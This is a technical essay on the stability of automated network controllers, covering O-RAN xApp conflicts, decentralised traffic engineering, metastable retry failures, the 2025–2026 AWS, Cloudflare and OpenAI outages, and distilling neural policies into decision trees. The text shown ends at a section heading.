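In July 1987, engineers replaced the measured delay with a routing metric that changed less. On a standard line, the new metric stayed constant until the line was half full and never rose above three times its minimum. It also took earlier measurements into account, and each update could change it by only about half its value on an idle line. The same 75 percent load now diverted less than 30 percent of the traffic. Routes could still oscillate, but the size of the oscillations was limited.

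Average round-trip delay fell from 635 milliseconds in May 1987 to 339 in August, although traffic grew by 13 percent. The August traffic travelled shorter distances, which explains part of the improvement. Khanna and Zinky attribute most of the drop in delay to the new metric, and a sharp fall in lost packets just after the change supports their view.

Most later routing protocols avoided the problem by ignoring load. EIGRP, for example, can include a link's load in its metric, but this option is off by default, according to *Testing Implementation of FAMTAR* (2018). *A delay-based routing metric* (2014) argues that such oscillations are generally unavoidable under congestion, though a protocol can slow them down. The worst-case swings in its own design took minutes.

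The ARPANET's engineers could read the routing rule, see why its gain was too high and cap it. A neural policy also has a gain, which is how much its output changes when a measurement changes, but this gain varies with the situation and isn't written anywhere in the code. Canopy's noise property in effect limits this gain, but only for one sender at a time.

### Three kinds of conflict between xApps

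Unlike the ARPANET's nodes, which all followed one rule towards one goal, the xApps in an open RAN may come from different suppliers and have opposing goals. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group that writes the specifications, recognises three kinds of conflict, which Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) define in *PACIFISTA*.

- In a direct conflict, two programs control the same setting. An energy-saving program lowers a cell's transmit power, for example, while a coverage program raises it so that distant phones get a better signal.
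- In an indirect conflict, the programs control different settings, and engineers can observe how one affects the other. This would happen if the energy-saving program switched off the base station whose power the coverage program was adjusting.
- In an implicit conflict, the programs also control different settings, but nobody can observe the dependency directly. It may show up only as unexplained poor performance.

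*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) gives an example of an implicit conflict between energy saving and load balancing, in which phones that are moved to another cell get a poor signal there and more of their handovers fail. *ZODIAC* (2026) constructs an implicit conflict between two trained programs, one that assigns phones to base stations and one that sets transmit power. Each program keeps total power within a limit when it runs alone, so both would pass separate tests, but their combined actions can exceed the limit.

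### Measuring and resolving conflicts

Brach del Prever and colleagues measured direct conflicts on Colosseum, a testbed in which real software-defined radios communicate through emulated radio conditions. Two programs, one designed to raise throughput and the other to save energy, controlled how many of a cell's 50 blocks of spectrum went to one class of customers. The throughput program alone delivered about 4 megabits per second, and the energy-saving program alone kept the allocation to about 5 blocks. When both ran, the allocation oscillated and neither program met its goal. Throughput was about half of what the throughput program delivered alone, and the cell used more spectrum than under the energy-saving program alone.

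A later comparison of what appears to be the same pair gives a loss of 32 percent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two programs with similar allocations still lost 16 percent. But a loss for one class of customers can be a gain for another. In this milder case, the program that gave the first class less spectrum gave 51 percent more to customers who need short delays, and their queue shrank by 84 percent.

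PACIFISTA is meant to catch such conflicts before deployment. It runs each program alone in a test environment, records its settings and the resulting performance, and gives each pair of programs a score from 0 to 1 for how much they differ. The operator then sets a tolerance. A tolerance of 0.25 would admit the pair that lost 16 percent, which scored 0.21, and block the pair that lost 32 percent, which scored 0.59. A strict tolerance leaves few programs that can run together.

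The score doesn't predict how the network will perform. In March 2026, Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues added such a prediction in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*. When two programs control the same setting, the latest instruction applies. If an energy-saving program acts every 2 seconds and a throughput program every 10, the energy-saving program makes five of every six changes. The predicted distribution of network performance is therefore five-sixths the energy-saving program's own distribution and one-sixth the throughput program's. Engineers don't have to run the programs together, which saves a lot of work because 20 programs form 190 pairs, even before anyone varies how often each program acts.

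On Colosseum, the predicted and measured distributions of throughput were close, with Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances of 0.08 to 0.17. The prediction of spectrum allocation in the example above was much worse, with a distance of 0.45. Both programs changed the allocation by three blocks at a time from its current level, and the energy-saving program kept enough blocks to serve its customers, so the allocation rarely fell as low as predicted. The method assumes that each program behaves the same alongside others as it does alone, and the researchers warn that the predictions may become less accurate when programs react strongly to each other.

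An operator also needs a way to settle conflicts as they happen. One option is a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the network and predicts the result of each possible action. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, July 2026) examines what happens when the twin is wrong. In the paper, an energy-saving program requests 10 milliwatts of transmit power and a coverage program requests 40 watts. An arbiter picks one of 21 settings across that range, using the twin's predictions of throughput minus a penalty for energy use. It also keeps a running average of the twin's errors. When that average passes a threshold, the arbiter stops using the twin's predictions and returns to the setting that has worked best so far on the live network.

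The test was a simulation, and the "twin" was the same simulator with the wrong transmit power for neighbouring cells. With an error of 10 decibels, a factor of ten in power, and a low penalty for energy use, the arbiter's regret was 0.55, compared with 11.19 for a method that always relied on the twin. Averaged over all error levels and energy penalties, normalised regret was 0.017 for the arbiter and 0.159 for the other method. Always granting the energy-saving request scored 0.046, so ignoring one program was better than relying on a faulty model. Compromising between the two requests is not always safe either, because throughput dipped about three-quarters of the way towards the coverage program's request, where interference between cells was worst.

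These results probably overstate how well the arbiter performs. The researchers chose its threshold using the same runs on which they report its performance, and the twin was perfectly accurate for the first ten steps, which gave the arbiter a good setting to return to.

*Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) separates conflicts that repeatedly resolve themselves, and so need no response, from those that repeatedly cause damage. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) adds a measure of uncertainty. Its system predicts the weakest signal in the cell and compares it with the operator's minimum, −95 dBm in the example, allowing a margin of 3.36 decibels based on past prediction errors. If the prediction is at least −91.64 dBm, both programs' requests go through. If it is below −98.36 dBm, the system limits or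 blocks the requested power reduction. Between those values, it holds back the reduction and waits half a second for the next measurement, repeating this up to a maximum number of times.

In simulation, this reduced unnecessary interventions by 30 percent. The system also has a statistical limit on how often it lets a harmful conflict through, but the limit holds only if future prediction errors resemble past ones, so distribution shift could invalidate it.

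| Study | Where it ran | Base stations and phones | How the conflicting programs behaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFISTA | Colosseum testbed | 1 and 6 | Random allocations around a fixed average |
| Prediction, March 2026 | Colosseum testbed | 1 and 3 | Hand-written steps of three blocks |
| Digital twin, July 2026 | MATLAB simulation | 7 and 42 | Two fixed power requests |
| Triage, November 2026 | ns-3 simulation | 13 and 117 | Opposing requests to change power |

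In the first three studies, the programs in conflict were not neural policies. PACIFISTA included three programs trained by reinforcement learning, but they shared a goal, and the researchers ran them separately and compared their behaviour. The studies give good evidence that opposing goals cause oscillation and waste, but much less evidence about whether learned programs conflict more than hand-written ones.

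### Different views of the same demand

Controllers can also clash when they have the same goal and run the same software. Cloud companies used to compute routes for their worldwide networks on one central controller, where a fault could disrupt the whole network. To limit how far a failure spreads, some have divided the network into slices. Each slice has a controller that estimates demand and computes routes for the whole network, but applies them only in its own slice.

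The controllers read traffic counters at slightly different moments and lose some of the readings. Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2025) found in *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* that the controllers' traffic estimates differed by more than 10 percent for a quarter of all source-destination pairs in a large commercial network. These small differences can lead to very different routes because operators usually compute routes by linear programming, which can move most of the traffic between two almost equally good routes when demand changes slightly.

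In one example from Devraj and colleagues, 150 gigabits per second of traffic can take either of two paths. The first controller assigns 100 to the upper path and 50 to the lower, and the second controller does the opposite. Where the upper path enters the second controller's slice of the network, 100 gigabits per second arrive on a route planned for 50. They found that such mismatches can load links to 30 percent above their capacity. These controllers recompute routes only every five to ten minutes, so speed is not the cause.

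Their remedy, SYMPHONY, adds a penalty to the objective, *λ* Σ *u*², where *u* is the share of each link's capacity in use and *λ* is a constant. Squaring *u* favours an even spread of traffic and gives the problem a single best solution, which changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in demand. The controllers therefore arrive at similar routes without exchanging data. The penalty lowers the gain, as the ARPANET's revised metric did.

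The researchers tested SYMPHONY, though not in a live deployment, on six months of traffic data from a large content provider and on three other network maps. The tests used differences between controllers measured in a working network. In the worst case, traffic exceeding link capacity was 14 times smaller than with BlastShield, an existing decentralised design. On the provider's network, throughput stayed above 99.5 percent of what a perfectly informed central controller could achieve.

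Devraj and colleagues also compared SYMPHONY with DOTE, a neural network that learns to choose routes from past demand. They trained a separate copy for each slice on 300 consecutive sets of demands, then tested it on 100 later sets. When they picked the test sets at random, DOTE was about as good as SYMPHONY at limiting the load on the busiest links, but worse at delivering traffic without congestion. When they picked the test sets that differed most from the training data, DOTE was worse at both. SYMPHONY uses no training data and recomputes its routes from each estimate of demand.

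The comparison doesn't show why DOTE did worse on unusual demands. Each copy may have chosen poor routes, or the copies' choices may have conflicted more. The designers of the competing method also chose the training set, which was fairly small. Still, the result is consistent with other learned controllers doing worse outside their training range, and here several such controllers have to make compatible choices.

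### When several controllers learn at once

A learning controller's environment includes the other controllers. For two controllers, the probability that action *a* takes the network from state *s* to state *s*′, as the first controller experiences it, is

*P*₁(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ *π*₂(*b* | *s*) · *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*)

The sum runs over the second controller's possible actions *b*, and *π*₂(*b* | *s*) is the probability that its policy picks *b*. The term *P* describes the network. If the second controller updates its policy, *P*₁ changes even if every link, phone and customer stays the same. This is concept drift for the first controller, and when the first controller adapts, it changes the second controller's environment.

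The five controllers on one link show how the learning itself can oscillate. A single controller does best with a gain of 0.25, which removes an excess fastest in the long run. Five controllers that each trained alone would all learn 0.25, and their combined gain of 1.25 would be unstable. If they then learn together on the live link, the combined gain is 1.0 too high, so each lowers its own gain by that amount, stopping at zero. Nothing then corrects the load, so each returns to 0.25 and the cycle repeats.

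If each controller instead adjusts by a tenth of the discrepancy, the combined gain falls from 1.25 to 0.75, then to 0.5 and 0.375, and approaches 0.25. Real learners have a harder task because they must infer from noisy results whether the combined gain is too high. They may also explore at random, and each one's experiments disturb the others' measurements.

When several controllers learn at the same time, some of the usual safeguards become less reliable. A policy's stored experience may partly reflect how other controllers behaved before their last update. The arbiter with the digital twin returns to the setting that worked best in the past, which assumes that the best setting changes slowly, but it may change quickly if neighbouring cells keep learning.

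There is also evidence that simultaneous learning can work. Competing Vivace senders provably settle at equal rates, and ACC worked well in production with a learning agent on every switch. In both cases, one team designed all the learners, including their rewards and how quickly they adapt, whereas no single team does this for xApps from competing suppliers.

Some researchers have tried to add the missing coordination. Almohammedi and colleagues describe an earlier system in which two learning xApps share their intended actions, which improved throughput and reduced packet loss compared with independent learning. Another approach uses distillation to merge several xApps into one policy. But Brach del Prever and colleagues point out in *PACIFISTA* that team learning requires coordination during training. Suppliers that train their programs separately may not provide it.

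None of the four xApp studies in the table tested several policies updating their parameters at the same time, so there is little direct evidence of how often simultaneous learning causes problems in mobile networks. An operator could let one policy learn at a time and freeze the rest, which would give each a steadier environment while it learns. But with ten policies each learning for a day, every policy would wait nine days for its next turn while the other nine changed.

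## Failure cascades and failures that outlast their cause

Oscillating controllers waste capacity, but much of the traffic usually still gets through. The worst outages happen when one failure causes others, or when service stays down after engineers have repaired the original fault. Most of what engineers know about such outages comes from ordinary automation, so its failures are a useful guide to how learned controllers could fail.

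### Four kinds of failure

A local fault affects one component, such as a base station that loses power. Neighbouring stations keep working, and phones can move to them.

In a common-cause failure, one defect makes many components fail at once. If an operator installs the same faulty software on 1,000 base stations, all of them may fail, even though none of them affects the others.

In a failure cascade, one failure, or the response to it, causes failures elsewhere. Suppose three servers each receive 80 requests a second and can handle at most 100. One breaks down, and a load balancer moves its traffic to the other two. Each now receives 120 requests a second and fails too.

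A metastable failure is a degraded state that sustains itself after its trigger has ended, so fixing the trigger does not restore service. An outage can be both a cascade and a metastable failure, because "cascade" describes how a failure spreads and "metastable" describes why it lasts.

### How retries keep a server overloaded

A hypothetical server can process 100 requests a second and receives 80 new ones. A client that gets no reply within one second sends its request again, up to two more times. Replies normally arrive well within a second, so clients don't retry.

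Now a fault halves the server's capacity to 50 requests a second for ten seconds. The queue grows by 30 requests a second, and after about 1.7 seconds new requests wait more than one second. Their clients give up and send another attempt. The server gets no signal that they have given up, so it processes the abandoned attempts too. Before long each request produces three attempts, or 240 a second in total.

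When the fault ends, about 1,400 attempts are waiting, and 240 more arrive each second at a server that can handle only 100. The server runs at full capacity, but all its replies arrive too late to be useful. The queue keeps growing by 140 attempts a second, even though clients never had more than 80 new requests a second.

The queue shrinks only if three attempts per request fit within the server's capacity, so the load has to fall below 100/3, or about 33 requests a second. Between 33 and 100 requests a second, the server may work normally or stay overloaded, depending on what happened earlier.

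These figures are for a worst case in which every client uses both retries without waiting longer before each one, and a retry takes as much work as an original request. The server also handles attempts in order of arrival, never discards expired ones and has no limit on its queue. Changing just one of these conditions can remove the problem. If the server immediately rejects any attempt it can't answer within a second, and rejecting takes almost no work, every answer it sends is useful and completes a request. It then has to complete at most 80 requests a second, which it can do.

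### How often this happens

In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) drew on years of operating large systems to describe the pattern as a single class of failure. They noted that such failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Brooker (2021) praised the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers and people in health care and operations research already knew the problem well.

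A year later, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At least 4 of 15 major outages over a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs accounted for about 45 percent of the triggers, and load spikes appeared in about 35 percent of incidents. Engineers recovered in over 55 percent of cases by directly reducing the load.

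The survey can't show how common metastable failures are among all outages, because companies mostly publish reports on severe ones. The researchers also had to use their judgement where a report lacked detail. But the survey shows that these failures occur in many different systems.

It also explains that operators accept the risk because running below the safe limit all the time would mean paying for capacity that is idle on most days. For example, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90 percent of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

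Retries add load, but a failure can also sustain itself by reducing capacity. Huang and colleagues describe how garbage collection, the routine clearing of unused memory, did this at Twitter. A busy server has more memory to clear, which leaves less processing time for requests, so more requests pile up in memory.

### Predicting metastable failures

Load tests alone are a poor way to find these failures in advance. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* that there are far too many combinations of settings and conditions to test them all. Mathematical models can help narrow down which ones to test.

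*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, October 2025) models a server as a random process with two variables, the number of requests in the queue or in service and the number of failed requests waiting for a retry. For each combination of values, the model gives the rates at which requests arrive, finish, are retried or are abandoned.

In the main example, the server can handle an average of 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for a reply and retry up to three times. A short queue tends to shrink, but beyond roughly 65 requests, enough of them time out and are retried that the queue tends to grow. In a simulation, the load rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, and the queue still hadn't emptied 600 seconds after the load returned to normal.

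Alvaro and colleagues define metastability by how rarely the system leaves such a state. In the example there are two metastable states, one with an empty queue and one with a full queue. The condition is

*N* · *p*(escape) / *p*(attract) ≪ 1

Here *N* is the number of possible states. The escape probability, *p*(escape), is the chance that a system in one metastable state reaches the other before returning to where it started. The attraction probability, *p*(attract), is the chance that a system starting in any other state reaches a metastable state before returning to where it started. The formula uses the largest escape probability and the smallest attraction probability. With 2,000 states, an escape probability of one in a billion and an attraction probability of one in a hundred, the result is 0.0002, so the system is strongly metastable.

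The definition also leads to an estimate of how long the failure lasts. The model's rates form a matrix. One of its eigenvalues is always zero, and in a metastable system another is very close to zero. The expected time to escape is roughly one divided by the size of this second eigenvalue. If its size is 0.0001 per second, for example, escape takes about 10,000 seconds on average, or almost three hours.

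The system always recovers eventually in this model, but recovery can take too long to be useful. Two connected servers, modelled on an industrial service, took about 10 million seconds, or almost four months, to settle.

The model also predicts that engineers can bring rapid recovery in the main example by cutting the load from 9.5 to 8 requests a second, and a simulation confirmed this. The worst-case rule from the retry example would have required a cut to 2.5, because each request can produce four attempts. The difference is probably due to the queue limit of 100 requests. A full queue takes about 10 seconds to process, only slightly longer than the nine-second timeout, so many replies still arrive in time.

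These tests compared the model with detailed simulations, not with measurements from a live outage. The model's predictions were inaccurate until the researchers adjusted its arrival rate and timeout to match simulated runs. They also report that models with three or fewer servers reproduced many problems at a large cloud company in hours instead of weeks.

Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Modeling Metastability* that a metastable state in their model requires a feedback cycle, though a cycle alone isn't enough. An ordinary queue has one, since its length depends on its previous length, yet it empties normally. They also reported that some metastable failures in data centres were oscillations, like the conflicts between network controllers, rather than steady overload.

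*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a definition that covers both forms. It gives each component a "potential", a number that measures how far the component is from a good state. A server's potential could be the number of requests in its queue beyond what it can handle in one step. Each component, left to itself in good conditions, brings its own potential down to zero.

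A metastable fault is a cycle of such components in which each one's actions can raise the next one's potential or stop it from falling. A metastable failure occurs when the system never settles at zero potential even though outside conditions are good. Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that every metastable failure requires a metastable fault. But a fault may do no harm, depending on the order in which the components act. In a retry storm, the server can put new requests and retries in separate queues and answer the new requests first. Clients then receive more useful replies, and the retries die out. Limiting the number of retries is not enough to remove the problem.

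They applied the method to an incident at a large gaming platform, where a program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Some servers crashed, and the remaining ones became so overloaded that they failed to send the manager the regular signals that show they are working. The manager put them to sleep and woke replacements. Waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep, so even fewer servers were active in the meantime, and the replacements were overloaded as soon as they started. The number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed servers had recovered.

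The remedy was to delay each order to sleep. The delay must be longer than the time a server takes to wake plus the time the manager waits for a signal. If these are 60 and 10 seconds, the delay must exceed 70 seconds. The researchers proved that this works after any temporary series of crashes, assuming that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. They reproduced the oscillation in a model of 40 servers but did not test the new manager on the platform.

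The 2025 model estimates how long recovery takes, and the 2026 method identifies which interaction to change, so the two complement each other. Both would be harder to apply to a learned controller. The 2025 model assumes that the rates for each state stay fixed, but they change if a policy keeps learning. The 2026 method requires that a component never raises its own potential, which isn't guaranteed for a neural policy unless engineers can prove it.

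### Four outages

Recent outages at large operators include all the kinds of failure described above. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes the most complicated one, which began on 19 October 2025. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Computers find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses.

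A program called the DNS Planner writes plans that list the addresses to use. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply these plans independently. One Enactor was unusually slow that night. It had checked that its plan was newer than the current one, but by the time it applied the plan, another Enactor had installed a much newer one. The slow Enactor overwrote this with its old plan. The other Enactor's clean-up process then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the database service with no addresses. The automation could not repair this, so engineers did it by hand.

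Engineers restored the database's addresses at 2:25 in the morning, but the outage continued. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each server, a record that it controls that server, and has to renew it every few minutes. Many leases had expired. The system tried to re-establish them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It was a metastable failure because the lease system still made no progress after the database was working again.

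AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 its engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the machines that managed the leases, which emptied their queues. All leases were back by 5:28, three hours after the original repair.

The cascade then reached the load balancers. A backlog delayed the network settings of new servers, so automatic health checks failed on healthy servers. The results alternated between failure and success, which overloaded the checking system and triggered an automatic failover that removed working capacity. Engineers solved this by switching off the failover at 9:36.

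A month later, a common-cause failure hit Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. Cloudflare (2025) traces it to a change in database permissions that produced duplicate entries in a file. The file lists the inputs for a machine-learning model that estimates whether a request comes from a bot, and Cloudflare regenerates it every few minutes and sends it to every machine in its network. The duplicates pushed the file over a limit of 200 inputs, which crashed the software that handles web traffic. Within minutes, a large share of the Cloudflare-dependent services that ThousandEyes monitored were returning errors (*Cloudflare Outage Analysis*, 2025).

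Diagnosis was slow because the network kept recovering. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so each new file could be good or bad. Engineers initially suspected an attack, and a coincidental failure of Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, made that seem more likely. After they restored the file, a backlog of logins and retries overloaded the customer dashboard until they added capacity.

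The bot-detection model did not make the decision that caused the crash, but a learned component was involved in a smaller problem. An older version of the software kept passing traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many real visitors.

On 20 February 2026, a faulty task withdrew many of Cloudflare's routes (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to other networks how to reach them. Cloudflare had added a clean-up task as part of a programme to replace risky manual changes with safer automated ones. The task was supposed to fetch only the prefixes awaiting deletion, but it left a value blank in its query, so it received the whole list and began deleting it. An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes,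 when about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of the total, were unreachable.

The last outage involved automation meant to protect the network. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 23 July an infrastructure provider's maintenance system included more devices than intended and removed routes that carried traffic to OpenAI's services. The provider reversed the change, and services began to recover. Its automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic, then activated in more regions and dropped traffic. Service returned after engineers had the protection lifted for critical systems. OpenAI doesn't explain why the protection activated. One guess is that traffic returning all at once looked like an attack.

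| Outage | Main kind of failure | Time to find the cause | Time to recovery | Learned component in the harmful decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Cascade with a metastable phase | 50 minutes for the DNS fault | 2 h 37 min for DNS, 14 h 32 min overall | None mentioned |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Common cause | 2 h 9 min | 3 h 2 min for most traffic, 5 h 38 min overall | No, although the faulty file fed a learned model |
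| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Local software fault with wide effects | 50 minutes | 5 h 7 min | None mentioned |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Cascade | Not given; engineers began moving traffic after 65 minutes | 6 h 42 min | Not stated for the attack protection |

The times in the table come from the operators' timelines, which do not always match their summaries. Cloudflare's summary of the February outage gives a duration one hour longer than its timeline does. Its November report gives both 11:20 and 11:28 as the start, and the table uses 11:28.

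AWS, Cloudflare and OpenAI do not report that a learned controller made the harmful decision in any of these outages. Four outages are too few to show how often learned controllers cause failures, but they show that conventional automation can cause very serious ones.

Hicks argues in *Looking Ahead* that in the AWS outage and Cloudflare's November outage, every component worked as designed and only the interaction between components failed. That is a little generous, since AWS describes its fault as a latent defect. Hicks also expects autonomous agents that act within milliseconds to make such interactions more dangerous. The concern is reasonable, though the forecast comes from a company that sells network monitoring.

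### How a learned controller could make an outage worse

If many devices run the same policy, one weakness could make them all fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Engineers often train a single policy and install it on many devices, as they did with ACC's switches. Cloudflare's November outage shows that one bad file can disable machines across a whole network, and a faulty model update could spread the same way. Tests have also shown that individual learned controllers perform very badly under certain conditions. Many copies might encounter such a condition together, but this is an inference, and it would require a shared disturbance, such as a cut cable that lengthens the route for thousands of senders.

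Suppose each of 1,000 cells has an independent 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. About ten fail each day, and their neighbours can take over. Now suppose the cells all run the same policy, and each day there is a 1 percent chance of a shared condition that defeats it. All 1,000 then fail together about one day in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same, but no neighbours are left to help. Hand-written rules carry this risk too, since every Cubic sender follows the same rule.

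A learned controller that has not been trained on overload could then prolong the failure. Emulator tests have shown that learned controllers can perform badly outside their training range, and Alvaro and colleagues' model shows that a queue's behaviour can reverse once it is long enough. The claim that these effects would combine is an inference. In the retry example, a policy trained in normal conditions would learn that accepting ten more requests a second produces ten more useful replies, but after the failure it should accept far fewer requests.

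A controller that keeps learning might not discover this in time. Suppose it tries small changes, as Vivace does, and its reward is the number of useful replies. At 80 requests a second, its reward is zero. If it cuts the load by 5 percent to 76, clients still make 228 attempts a second and the reward stays at zero, so it has no reason to cut further. It would need 18 such cuts in a row to get below 33 requests a second, and would then have to wait for the queue to clear. A reward that also penalized queue growth would help, because the first cut slows that growth from 140 to 128 attempts a second. These figures are calculated from a simple example, not measured in an experiment.

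A policy that keeps learning during an outage could cause further trouble after the repair. In simulations, Hamadanian and colleagues found that policies can forget one workload while they train on another. If a policy updated every 1.6 seconds, as OnRL's did, it would go through almost 6,900 updates in the roughly three hours AWS took to restore its leases. It might then handle normal traffic badly when that traffic returned, which would keep the network degraded. Restarting the machines would empty the queues, as it did at AWS, but it would not restore the old policy unless engineers had saved a copy. This too is an inference. Freezing the policy when an outage begins would prevent the problem.

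Faster control could make these failures worse. AWS's and OpenAI's accounts show that automatic responses can spread a failure while engineers are still working on the first problem. The harm a fast controller could do in that time would depend on what each decision could change. A poor choice of encoding affects one transmission, but withdrawing a route can cut off a customer.

### When fast control stops a cascade

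Acting quickly can also prevent a failure from sustaining itself. In the retry example, about 1.7 seconds pass between the loss of capacity and the first requests that will time out. No engineer can respond that fast, but a program that measures the queue every 100 milliseconds can. If it immediately starts refusing 30 of the 80 new requests that arrive each second, the queue stays short and the server recovers as soon as its capacity returns.

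Delay makes recovery much slower. If the program limits new requests to 30 a second when the ten-second fault ends, clients make 90 attempts a second and the server clears its backlog of 1,400 in a little over two minutes. If an engineer imposes the same limit 50 minutes later, more than 420,000 attempts are waiting, and clearing them takes almost 12 hours. In practice, the engineer would restart the server and discard the queue instead.

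A fixed limit on requests can reduce load without any learning. A learned controller might do better where capacity changes often and no single limit is suitable, but the simulations by Alvaro and colleagues only support the claim that reducing load helps. They don't show that learning when to reduce it adds any benefit.

Automatic protection also needs limits. AWS plans to cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, and Cloudflare plans a "circuit breaker" to stop changes that are too fast or too broad. Cloudflare's clean-up task withdrew about 22 prefixes a minute on average, so a limit of 100 prefixes would have stopped it after about five minutes instead of 50.

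Such a cap would work equally well on a learned controller, because it applies to the action regardless of how the controller chose it. But engineers have to decide which actions to cap. Removing healthy servers more slowly would have helped AWS, but if a controller were slow to refuse new requests, a retry storm would have time to start.

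## What explanations of a fast controller can and cannot show

To decide which actions to cap, engineers need to know what a controller is likely to do. They can work this out by reading a hand-written rule, but they can't tell from a list of 3,500 parameters how a neural policy will respond to a full queue. Explanation methods try to describe the policy's behaviour in a form people can follow.

Nobody can review individual decisions as they happen in a millisecond control loop, so engineers can use explanations only beforehand, when they approve a controller and design its limits, or afterwards, when they look for the cause of a problem.

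### Who needs an explanation, and how soon

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) separates explanations of a whole policy, of a sequence of interactions and of a single action. It also distinguishes policies that people can read directly from opaque ones that need a separate explanation. For a network operator, these distinctions lead to four needs. The times in the table are rough estimates.

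| Need | Typical question | Who asks | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, meaning that people can read the rule itself | What will the controller do if the delay doubles? | Engineers who approve it and set its limits | Before deployment |
| Explanation of the whole policy | Which measurements make it slow down? | Developers and approving engineers | Before each release |
| Explanation of one decision | Why did this phone change cells? | Support staff and developers | Hours or days afterwards |
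| Reconstruction of an incident | Which decisions and events led to the outage? | Engineers restoring service, then investigators | Minutes for a first diagnosis, days for a full account |

Reconstructing an incident depends mainly on good records. Engineers need the controller's inputs, its actions, the version of the policy and any random choices it made. They also need the actions of other controllers, since an interaction between controllers may have caused the incident. If a cell makes 1,000 decisions a second and each record takes 200 bytes, it produces about 17 gigabytes of records a day. Keeping only the last hour takes 720 megabytes, but engineers then have to save the records soon after an incident.

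### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Ericsson's researchers used distillation to turn a large neural network into a small one. Distillation can also turn a neural policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Metis did this for networking policies in 2020, and Trustee refined the approach in 2022.

Suppose engineers record 100 decisions by a neural rate controller, which raised the rate 60 times and cut it 40 times. Software then tests many yes-or-no conditions and keeps the one that best separates the two actions. In this example, the condition is that the current round-trip time is more than 1.2 times the shortest one so far. The controller cut the rate in 33 of the 35 decisions where this was true, and raised it in 58 of the 65 where it was false.

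One measure of the improvement is the chance that two decisions drawn at random from the same group differ. It falls from 0.48 before the split to 0.16 after it. The software then splits the 65 low-delay decisions by asking whether packet loss exceeds 1 percent, which gives this tree:

| Round trip compared with the shortest | Packet loss | Tree's action | Policy raised | Policy cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
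| At most 1.2 times | At most 1% | Raise | 57 | 1 |
| At most 1.2 times | Above 1% | Cut | 1 | 6 |
| Above 1.2 times | Any | Cut | 2 | 33 |

An engineer can see from this tree before deployment that if traffic moves to a route whose round trip is more than 1.2 times as long, the tree will keep cutting the rate even when there is no queue. Orca and Astraea have a similar weakness, and asking about route changes might have exposed it before any experiment did.

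Decision trees that explain real controllers can be hard to read. In *Agua*, Patel, Han and colleagues (2025) used Trustee to build a decision tree that explains Gelato, a neural controller that picks the quality of streamed video. The full tree had 195 decision points. Even after pruning, it had 61, and explaining one choice of low quality took seven conditions on several measurements from different times.

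### Fidelity and rare situations

Researchers usually judge such a copy by its fidelity, the share of decisions on which it agrees with the original policy:

*F* = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*f*(*x*ᵢ) = *f*′(*x*ᵢ)]

Here *f* is the policy, *f*′ is the explanation, and each of the *n* test inputs adds 1 to the sum if both give the same action. The small tree agrees with the policy on 57 + 6 + 33 = 96 of the 100 decisions, so its fidelity on that data is 96 percent, though a fair test would use new data.

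An explanation with high overall fidelity can still be wrong every time a rare situation occurs. Suppose a link is overloaded in 5,000 of a million decisions, and the controller cuts the rate only then. The explanation "this controller never cuts the rate" is correct for 99.5 percent of decisions and wrong in every overload. The reverse mistake is worse, because engineers might approve a dangerous controller if its explanation shows it cutting the rate during overload when it actually raises it.

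Test sets can easily miss rare situations. Patel and colleagues tested explanations of Aurora, an early neural congestion controller, on 4,000 decisions. A random sample of that size has a 67 percent chance of containing no example of a situation that occurs once in 10,000 decisions. Engineers can reduce this problem by deliberately generating overloads, heavy losses and route changes, then reporting the explanations' fidelity separately for each.

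Fidelity also treats all disagreements alike. Aurora adjusts its rate in discrete steps, by a factor between one half and two. An explanation that picks one step above Aurora's choice is counted as just as wrong as one that doubles the rate when Aurora would halve it. Trustee's fidelity for Aurora was only 0.215, which is poor, but that figure doesn't show how far its answers were from Aurora's.

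### Shortcuts in the training data

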